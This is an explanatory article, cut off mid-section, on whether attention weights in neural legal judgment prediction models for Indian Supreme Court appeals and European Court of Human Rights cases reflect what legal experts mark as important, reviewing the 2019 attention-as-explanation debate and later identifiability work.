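# Do attention weights in legal prediction models match what legal experts consider important?

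## What are legal prediction models, attention weights and expert rationales?

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision, or the legal provisions at stake, from the text of a case. Researchers now mostly use neural networks for this task, and many of these networks contain attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each part of the text contributes to an internal summary of the whole. Developers can display the weights as coloured highlights over a judgment, which users may easily take for the model's reasons. Lawyers can check whether the highlights fall on the passages they would have picked, but this does not establish whether the highlights show what the model used to reach its prediction.

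Interest in such models is partly practical. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, expected lawyers to use them to estimate the chance of winning a case, and human rights organisations to use them to look for bias in past decisions. Both uses depend on knowing why a model makes a particular prediction.

### An Indian appeal and a Strasbourg application

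*Singhal Ajit Kumar & Another Vs Ujayarsingh and Others* (1961), a Supreme Court of India case, concerned the estate of Raja Ajit Singh, who died in 1910 and left two widows and a son born outside marriage. The son took half the estate and the widows the other half. After both widows had died, people claiming to be the Raja's next heirs sued for the estate and lost, both at trial and in the Nagpur High Court. The main question on appeal was whether the son could take the widows' half as well. The judges reasoned that he had the status of a son under Hindu law and was a nearer heir than the claimants, and that the widows had only postponed the succession to their half. They dismissed the appeal.

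For a prediction model, the outcome of the 1961 case is a single label, "reject". Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) built the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) for this prediction task in *ILDC for CJPE*. Paul and Goyal (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, used a version with about 35,000 Supreme Court documents. Many of these documents decide several appeals at once, and the label is "accept" if the court accepted at least one of them. The input is the judgment without its final decision. For the 1961 case, this means deleting the closing statement that the appeal "fails and is dismissed" but keeping the passage in which the judges hold that the son succeeded to the other half. Because the input contains the court's reasoning, the task is closer to inferring the end of a document than to forecasting a case before the hearing.

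The other main body of data comes from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR). The court hears claims that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments set out the facts in numbered paragraphs. Models for this court usually receive only those facts. The label may be the articles of the Convention that the court found violated, or those that the applicant alleged were violated. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) uses the allegations, because a reader can usually infer them from the facts, whereas the court's ruling depends heavily on earlier case law. A case can involve several of the 40 articles in the paper's data, so the model gives a separate answer for each article.

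In the case *K.I. v. Russia*, some paragraphs describe ill-treatment, which points to Article 3, the prohibition of torture. Four others report that the authorities kept extending the applicant's detention, which points to Article 5, the right to liberty. A correct prediction names both articles. Chalkidis and colleagues' model selected only paragraphs about ill-treatment and missed the Article 5 allegation.

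### How a judgment becomes numbers

Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Most of the systems discussed here build on the language model BERT, whose list has about 30,500 tokens. Common English words have their own tokens, but software using a list drawn from American or European text would probably split words such as "lathi" (a stick) and "daroga" (a constable), which appear in Indian judgments.

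Each token then receives a vector, which is a list of numbers. In BERT-base, the standard size, each vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers of computation revise it in turn. These revisions add context, so "appeal" has different final vectors in a sentence about a court and a sentence about a charity. Every input also starts with a marker token, whose final vector can serve as a summary of the whole input.

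Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers hide about 15% of the tokens in a large body of unlabelled text and adjust the model's 110 million parameters so that it predicts the hidden tokens better. BERT's original pre-training also included predicting whether one passage follows another. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer and train the model further on labelled examples, such as judgments labelled "accept" or "reject".

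BERT's pre-training used general English text, including Wikipedia. LEGAL-BERT has the same architecture, but its pre-training used legislation and court documents from Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States, including judgments of the ECtHR. Training on unlabelled text from one field is called domain pre-training. Paul and Goyal created InLegalBERT by continuing LEGAL-BERT's pre-training on 5.4 million Indian legal documents.

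All these models share BERT's limit of 512 tokens at a time, but the training cases in the 2019 ECtHR dataset average about 2,400 words. When Chalkidis and colleagues cut each case off at the limit, BERT scored 17.0 at predicting whether the court had found any violation, while random guessing scored 49.1. These scores are macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall over both possible answers and has a maximum of 100. They attributed BERT's low score to the missing text. The model may also have given every case the same answer, since that would produce an average recall of exactly 50% over the two answers, which is what they reported.

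They addressed this with hierarchical BERT. BERT processes each factual paragraph separately to produce a vector, and a second, smaller network combines these into one vector for the case. An output layer then makes a prediction from that vector. This model scored 82.0, the best in the comparison, though an older hierarchical network without BERT came close at 80.5.

Paul and Goyal used a variant for the Indian appeals. Because the ILDC texts are not already divided into sentences, they cut each document into chunks of 128 tokens. They kept the last 128 chunks because Malik and colleagues had found the end of a judgment especially helpful for prediction. BERT produces a vector for each chunk. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order, then revises each vector using those of neighbouring chunks, and an attention step combines the results into a single vector.

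### Self-attention and pooling attention

Attention occurs at two places in such a model. Inside BERT, self-attention lets every token draw information from every other token in the same chunk. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another give a score for that pair, and the scores determine how much of each value flows into the first token's new vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced this design, known as the transformer, gives the formula for what it calls scaled dot-product attention. In *Attention Is All You Need* it reads:

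Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one row per token. The product QKᵀ contains the score of every query with every key. dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with dₖ. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying the weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

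BERT-base performs this calculation twelve times in parallel in each of its twelve layers, and each parallel copy is called a "head". A single chunk of 128 tokens therefore produces 144 tables of 128 by 128 weights, or about 2.4 million weights in total.

Pooling attention is much simpler. It has one distribution, and its only job is to merge several vectors into one. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the vectors of the chunks, a small learned function gives each chunk a score sᵢ, and the model computes

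aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

h = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention weight of chunk i, and h is the vector for the whole document. Chalkidis and colleagues, like many researchers of the period, call this step self-attention too, so readers have to check which of the two kinds of attention a heatmap shows.

As an invented example, suppose the 1961 judgment fills only three chunks: the family history, the discussion of Hindu law, and the conclusion about the widows' half. Suppose also that each chunk vector has two numbers instead of 768, and that the score is their sum.

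| Chunk | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Family history | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| 2. Hindu law | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| 3. Conclusion | (0, 2) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The first number of the document vector is 0.090 × 1 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 0 = 0.335. The second is 0.090 × (−1) + 0.245 × 0 + 0.665 × 2 = 1.240. The output layer receives only this pair, (0.335, 1.240), and computes "accept" or "reject" from it.

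An attention weight measures a chunk's share in the mixture, which the output layer then turns into a prediction. A large weight therefore does not guarantee that the prediction rests mainly on that chunk. The third chunk has two thirds of the weight, but if the output layer used only the first of the two numbers, the chunk would add nothing to the result, because its vector has a zero there.

### From weights to a highlighted judgment

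To make a heatmap, a developer colours each stretch of text in a shade that represents its weight. In the example, the conclusion would be dark, the discussion of Hindu law pale and the family history almost white. Because the weights must sum to 1, some passage always receives colour, even if nothing in the document is relevant to the outcome. The shades are also relative, so a chunk can stand out with a small weight. In a document of 128 chunks, equal weights would each be less than 0.008, so a chunk with a weight of 0.05 would stand out strongly even though it makes up only a twentieth of the mixture.

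In an early legal example, Chalkidis and colleagues (2019) published a heatmap of attention weights for a case in which the ECtHR had found a violation of Article 3. The weights came from the older hierarchical network in their comparison, which pools first over the words of each fact and then over the facts. The first fact had a high weight although it seemed irrelevant. Facts 2 to 4, which also had high weights, report that police officers beat the applicant for several hours and that a forensic examination then diagnosed concussion. The words "concussion" and "bruises" had high weights, but so did "Kharkiv" and the names of the local police station and prosecutor's office, which the researchers took as a possible sign of bias.

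To follow up on that suspicion, they replaced names with general tags such as "location" and retrained the models. The network behind the heatmap scored 80.2 without the names and 80.5 with them, so it could do about as well without the words that had stood out. The original network may still have relied on those words, since retraining produces a different network. Hierarchical BERT's score fell somewhat more, from 82.0 to 80.1.

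The researchers themselves judged that the weights were wrong on the first fact and right on the next three. They had no lawyer's markings to compare the weights with. They also warned that attention scores were "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust", and cited one of the first papers in the long dispute over whether attention explains anything.

When a case has several allegations, a model with a single pooling distribution uses the same weights for every article, so its heatmap doesn't show which facts relate to an Article 3 complaint and which to an Article 5 complaint. The label-wise attention network, one of the models in the 2019 comparison, avoids this by computing a separate distribution for each article. It was slightly less accurate than hierarchical BERT at predicting which articles the court had found violated (a micro-averaged F1 of 57.6 against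 60.0).

### What the experts supply

An expert rationale, also called a gold rationale, is the set of passages that a legal expert marked as important for the outcome or the allegation. Researchers need it to compare highlights with legal opinion. Chalkidis and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom police officers beat after the arrest. The beating belongs in the rationale because it suggests a violation of Article 3, but the applicant's birth in 1984 and residence in Switzerland do not, since they support no allegation.

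For a 2021 dataset, a lawyer with experience of the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. A rationale can be long, and in *Knezevic v. Croatia* it covers 10 of the 15 facts. For thousands of other cases, the researchers had only silver rationales, which they collected automatically from the factual paragraphs that the court cites in its reasoning. These are cheaper but noisier, since a court may cite a fact for purely technical reasons.

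The Indian counterpart is ILDC-expert, 56 Supreme Court documents in which five legal experts marked the passages that explain the decision. Researchers still rely on it. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes the ILDC as the standard benchmark for Indian legal text, and *Vichara* (2026), a study of appeal prediction, uses the same 56 cases as one of its two test sets.

"Important" means slightly different things in the two collections. The Indian experts were given whole judgments and could mark the judges' own arguments. The ECtHR expert marked facts that support a complaint, regardless of how the court later ruled on it. So a model whose highlights match one kind of marking may match the other poorly.

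### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

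Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with an imaginary system that shows a heatmap with each answer. The heatmap highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the heatmap has nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. The stakes are higher in their legal example, in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

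They therefore argue that human markings cannot be used to test faithfulness, because people do not know what the model did and would not need the explanation if they did. Markings record what a person thinks the model should have used, so a comparison with expert rationales measures plausibility, and does so imperfectly. The expert in the 2021 ECtHR study marked every relevant fact, but observed when reviewing the cases that some of the marked facts could often justify an allegation without the rest. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that a model which finds only some of these facts may still offer a convincing explanation, despite a low overlap score.

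A selection of paragraphs can also explain a model's prediction well while matching the expert's markings poorly. In *K.I. v. Russia*, the model's selection matched the expert's markings poorly. It left out the four paragraphs about detention, and the model failed to predict the Article 5 complaint about detention. The model in that study passes only the paragraphs it selects to its output layer, although their vectors may carry traces of the others, so the selection is probably a fairly accurate account of why the model missed that complaint.

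## Why do researchers disagree about whether attention explains a prediction?

In 2019 researchers began to test whether attention weights faithfully reflect what a model used. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded that they mostly do not. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), an independent study, found attention a noisy guide to importance. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that some of Jain and Wallace's experiments did not support their conclusion. The researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation and which changes to a trained network make a fair test.

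Most of these experiments tested a single layer of pooling attention in recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. None of the experiments used court texts. The results are still relevant to legal models that pool in the same way, such as Paul and Goyal's model for Indian appeals, which also has an LSTM before its attention step. They apply less directly to self-attention inside BERT, where the many layers and heads create additional problems.

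### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if a heatmap is faithful, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which goes through the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. Pooling attention and an output layer follow it. They trained the model on seven yes-or-no classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries. They also tested question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

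They also computed two other scores for every word. The gradient score measures how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that about 68% of all word pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

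The table gives average correlations for six of the datasets. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest averages among the classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
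| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column comes from a simpler model, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Its attention agrees much better with the gradient score on every dataset. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement in the other model. By the time that model computes attention, the vector at the position of "waste" may contain information from every other word in the review, but a heatmap colours only the word "waste".

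A low τ may also be due to noise, because a long document contains hundreds of irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is mostly random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, and also that attention might agree with the other measures on only the top few words. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores. On every dataset except SNLI, those two agreed better than attention and leave-one-out scores did, by more than 0.2 on average.

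### Different weights, same prediction

In their other test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, keeping the trained network and its word vectors fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even when a single word had held a large share of the weight.

They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while the prediction moves by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). To measure the distance between two sets of weights they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It builds on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

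KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Unlike KL divergence, JSD stays the same if p and q are swapped. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that share no words. On many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to that upper limit.

Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review. The original weights highlight "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model gives the review a score of 0.01, which means clearly negative. The adversarial weights highlight "was" instead, and the score is still 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to present either set of weights as the reason.

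The invented three-chunk version of the 1961 appeal shows how this can happen. Its chunk vectors were (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), with weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Swapping the first two weights changes the document vector from (0.335, 1.240) to (0.335, 1.085). An output layer that uses only the first number gives the same answer, although the family history now looks more important than the discussion of Hindu law. The weights matter less when the vectors are more alike, and an LSTM can make them very alike by spreading information across a text.

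The diabetes task was an exception, because changing the weights did change the output when the model predicted that a patient was diabetic. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are strong evidence of diabetes wherever they occur.

### Removing passages until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer. This is easier than identifying the important words of the original text, because the test does not penalize attention for what the encoder did to the words beforehand.

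Serrano and Smith used models that sorted Yahoo questions by topic and Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. Their main model was a hierarchical attention network, which combines words into sentences and then sentences into a document. The 2019 ECtHR heatmap came from a network with the same two steps. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer.

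To erase an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. They then reran the output layer on the resulting document vector and checked whether its answer had changed. In the 1961 example, erasing the conclusion would leave the other two chunks with weights of 0.269 and 0.731 and change the document vector to (1.000, −0.269).

Erasing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, which supports using attention as an explanation. But in the recurrent hierarchical model, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically pool ten sentences or fewer. They thought repetition partly explained it, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to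 classify it.

They therefore kept erasing items, from the highest weight down, until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures, because the items that drive the decision should be at the top. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, which here means how much a small change in each attention weight affects the decision.

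Removing words in order of attention often flipped the prediction with fewer removals than random order did, but it did worse than removing them in order of gradient. For 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient was faster on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention was. In some models that pooled hundreds of words at once, the typical document kept its original label until nearly every word had been removed, so a heatmap that highlights only a few words would explain such a decision poorly.

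The encoder also affected Serrano and Smith's results. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes each word only with its close neighbours, the decision changed after fewer items were removed. With no encoder, it took far fewer still, and ranking items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence over many positions.

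### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the swapped weights. The attention layer and the rest of the network learn together, so each depends on how the other works. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights for each text independently, without showing that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that some other combination of weights gave the same result, since an average IMDB review has 179 words and the model outputs only one number.

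They also rejected the idea that an explanation must be the only one. If a heatmap offers one explanation, the existence of others does not make it false.

Their own experiments used BiLSTM classifiers on six of the yes-or-no datasets. They first tested whether attention helped these models by fixing all attention weights at the same value, retraining the network and comparing F1 scores (here on a scale from 0 to 1). On the two news datasets the score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets from further tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The score fell more on the diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706.

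Jain and Wallace's comparison also lacked a baseline. Training the same network twice can produce different attention weights because each run starts from different random values. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in this random seed. The weights varied little on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but a great deal for patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were therefore less remarkable than they seemed. The variation is also a problem for anyone who relies on heatmaps, because the highlights would depend on the seed.

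### Training a model to have different attention

For a fairer version of the adversarial test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model to copy the predictions of an ordinary one while keeping its attention as different as possible. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷₐ and αₐ are the new model's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ_b and α_b are those of the ordinary model. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities. A larger λ makes training favor attention weights that differ more from the ordinary model's.

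On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found such a model, with weights that differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of more than 0.4 and no real loss in F1. How much further the weights could move without hurting F1 depended on the task. On IMDB, a model with a JSD of 0.615 still scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the ordinary model. On diabetes, the score fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. For the same change in prediction, Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had produced much larger differences in attention, which Wiegreffe and Pinter called a considerable exaggeration.

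They then tested whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones. They built a diagnostic model, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word without access to its neighbours. They gave it fixed attention weights from another source and trained its other parameters. If the weights are higher for informative words, the MLP should do well.

| Weights given to the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
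|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the MLP learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. The adversarial weights were much worse on every dataset except anemia, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed the anemia result to the high share of positive cases and to a few highly predictive words that an adversary cannot easily avoid.

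The test shows that ordinary attention contains information about which words matter for the task, but not that the LSTM itself used those words, since the MLP is a different model. On IMDB, the adversarial LSTM predicted as well as the ordinary one, even though its attention weights were useless to the MLP. This is likely because the LSTM had moved the evidence to other positions in the text, where its attention could still collect it.

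### Which claims survive

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's correlation result, which holds for recurrent encoders. They also confirm that a properly trained model can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, and they say this should caution anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Serrano and Smith's removal test adds evidence that does not depend on adversarial weights. Their method also changes weights after training, but it treats all the rankings it compares the same way, so the objection to swapping weights applies less to it.

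The broader claim in Jain and Wallace's title holds only partly. The diagnostic MLP shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, and they agree fairly well with other measures of importance when the encoder mixes little context into each vector. Jain and Wallace themselves limited their firm conclusions to recurrent models and noted that the attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights.

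Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the earlier experiments did not rule attention out as an explanation. Their title is sometimes taken to mean more, but they do not show that a given heatmap is faithful. They also argue that the dispute does not affect work that seeks only plausible explanations. A lawyer who wants to know why a model predicted "reject" needs more than a plausible explanation.

### The argument for saliency methods

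Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers in the dispute, the aim is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods are designed for this. Researchers even judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova saw no reason not to use the gradients directly.

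Their main technical argument concerns how much of the model each method covers. An attention weight describes one step in the middle of the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Saliency methods typically follow the whole path from the input word to the output. Two of the simplest scores for a word with input vector xᵢ are

gradient × input: ∇ₓᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

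occlusion: f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to zero)

where f(x) is the model's output for the class in question. Bastings and Filippova distinguish such scores from the plain gradient, which measures only sensitivity. As an invented example, take a model that computes f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the model is more sensitive to x₁. But x₁ contributed nothing to this output, and gradient × input gives the scores 0 and 2.

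Bastings and Filippova point out that gradients, like attention, are easy to obtain, since they take one line of code and one extra pass through the network. They also admit that saliency methods have weaknesses. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Some saliency methods give unreliable results, and no list of word scores can fully explain a deep network. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention could suit other users and aims, such as helping people finish a task faster.

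Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, supplied mathematics for part of this argument. They studied a classifier with one attention layer and derived what several methods compute for it. One of these is LIME, which removes random sets of words from a text, records the predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. For a long text with no repeated words and a single attention head, the LIME score of word t is approximately

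(3/2) · W(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

Here αₜ is the word's attention weight, vₜ is its value vector and W is the output layer. Primed terms are the same quantities for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. A heatmap displays only αₜ. If Wvₜ is zero, the word adds nothing, like the conclusion in the three-chunk example. If Wvₜ is negative, the word can count against the predicted class, but αₜ is always positive, so it cannot show this. A fact that favours the state would therefore have the same colour as one that favours the applicant, which is a serious gap for a lawyer.

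Lopardo and colleagues agree with Bastings and Filippova, though they do not consider any single method fully satisfactory. Their proof covers only one layer, and they expect approximation errors to build up in deeper networks.

### Replies and later work

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed the papers that followed the 2019 exchange. They replied to Bastings and Filippova that models learn attention anyway to improve their performance, so it would be convenient if it also explained the models, and that the dispute had already led researchers to develop more faithful kinds of attention. These are reasons to keep working on attention, but they are not evidence that an existing model's weights are faithful.

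Some of the work in the survey somewhat weakens the one experiment both sides had agreed on, Jain and Wallace's correlation test. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME and several gradient-based methods and found only slight agreement among them. They concluded that agreement between methods is not a sound test because a low correlation does not show which method is wrong. Their conclusion does not support attention as an explanation, however. Ju and colleagues (2021) sided with Wiegreffe and Pinter on swapped weights, arguing that a network with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

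Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that an LSTM's vectors for different words are very similar, which is why shuffling the attention weights changes predictions so little. They trained LSTMs to keep the vectors apart and obtained attention that was both more faithful and more plausible. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) relates the results to the type of task. It argues that when the input is a single text, attention works like a gate that scales each vector up or down, and its weights do not reflect the reasons for the prediction. This argument does not apply when a second text, such as a question, helps set the weights, and altering the weights in those tasks harms predictions more. Predicting a legal judgment from one document is a single-text task, the type where attention explained predictions least well.

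The evidence in the survey was also narrow. Of the 22 works with experiments in its overview table, 14 used a recurrent network, often on text classification alone. Bibal and colleagues still considered how to measure faithfulness an open question, because researchers often treat gradients or LIME as the truth, though these can also mislead. A year later, another survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that the dispute was unlikely to end soon.

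More recent work tends to treat raw weights as material for further analysis. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds them into established explanation methods. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that establishing what causes a prediction requires changing something in the model and observing the effect, not just inspecting weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and moves the test to models that generate text, including GPT-2 and versions of LLaMA with up to 3.2 billion parameters. Its experiments shift 16% to 24% of the attention and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

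Legal researchers still use pooling attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter to defend this use. Its model predicts which sections of the Indian Penal Code, or which articles of the European Convention, are relevant to a case. For each provision, the model computes separate attention weights over the sentences and presents the sentences with the highest weights as the explanation. It encodes each sentence without context from the others, the condition under which attention did best in 2019.

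Pawar and colleagues tested the explanations by removing the highlighted sentences and running the model again. On the Indian cases, 43.0% of the predicted provisions disappeared. On the ECtHR cases only 12.2% did, which they thought was probably due to long and repetitive descriptions of the facts. When they gave the model only the highlighted sentences, it repeated 70.9% of its Indian predictions and 90.2% of its ECtHR predictions. So the highlighted sentences were usually enough to produce the same prediction, but the ECtHR predictions seldom depended on them. They did not report the same figures for randomly chosen sentences. In a repetitive case file, a random selection might also have been enough, so the 90.2% is weak evidence that the sentences highlighted by attention were the ones that mattered most.

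## Which attention weights inside a transformer can be read as importance?

Most of the 2019 experiments tested a single pooling layer, so there was only one set of weights to display. BERT-base, by contrast, has 144 heads, each with its own table of weights for the same text. A common shortcut is to average the last layer's heads and display the marker token's row, because the output layer uses that token's vector. No rule makes this the right choice, and the weights from any head can be misleading.

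### Vectors that mix many words

In the first layer, an attention weight between "police" and "beaten" connects two words, but in later layers it connects two vectors that each already contain information from many words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 short texts. They computed how strongly a small change in each input token would alter a given vector, and expressed each token's effect as a share of the total.

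After the first layer, the median token contributed 30.6% of the vector at its own position. This share fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions. The colour on "beaten" in a last-layer heatmap therefore shows attention to a vector to which that word typically contributed about a tenth.

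However, the original word can usually be recovered from its last-layer vector. Brunner and colleagues identified 93% of tokens this way, using a simple learned transformation. Most of the added context came from nearby words, so a highlight is probably a better guide to a phrase than to a single word.

### Different weights, identical output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often does not determine its weights, a property called non-identifiability. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, each of which has 64 numbers in BERT-base. If a text has more than 65 tokens, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output.

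Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have single-number value vectors of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A heatmap of the first set highlights the middle token and a heatmap of the second highlights the other two, but later layers receive the same number. In a chunk of 128 tokens with 64-dimensional value vectors, the weights can change in at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions while still summing to 1 and leaving the head's output unchanged.

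To remove this ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Effective weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative. In BERT, they matched the raw weights on texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof takes the attention weights as given and ignores the queries and keys that produce them. A head can only produce weights that its queries and keys allow, so whether the weights are unique also depends on the size of the keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to swapping weights.

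In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to defend attention as an explanation. They argue that a faithful explanation must support the statement "had the attention been different, the prediction would have been different", which fails if many sets of weights give the same prediction. Their "efficient attention" is a variant of effective attention whose weights always sum to 1. Any two sets of weights that give the same head output have the same efficient version, so the efficient weights are unique for that output. In the example, both sets reduce to one third for each token.

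Naim and Asher's proof that efficient weights are never negative is mistaken. With the same values of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 reduce to efficient weights of 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. Their uniqueness result still holds.

Their experiments used Wiegreffe and Pinter's setup, which has one attention layer instead of a full transformer. Replacing the weights with their efficient versions changed the predictions by 0.005 or less on average. Replacing every weight a with 1 − a before the projection changed them by 0.06 to 0.18. This shows that a drastic change in attention affects predictions, but it doesn't show that the largest weight marks the most important word. The three tokens in the example have equal efficient weights, although they add 0, 0.333 and 0.667 to the output.

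### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring what each token adds to a head's output. They write the output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's vector after the head's value and output transformations. Their measure, norm-weighted attention, is the length of the product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. The following numbers are invented.

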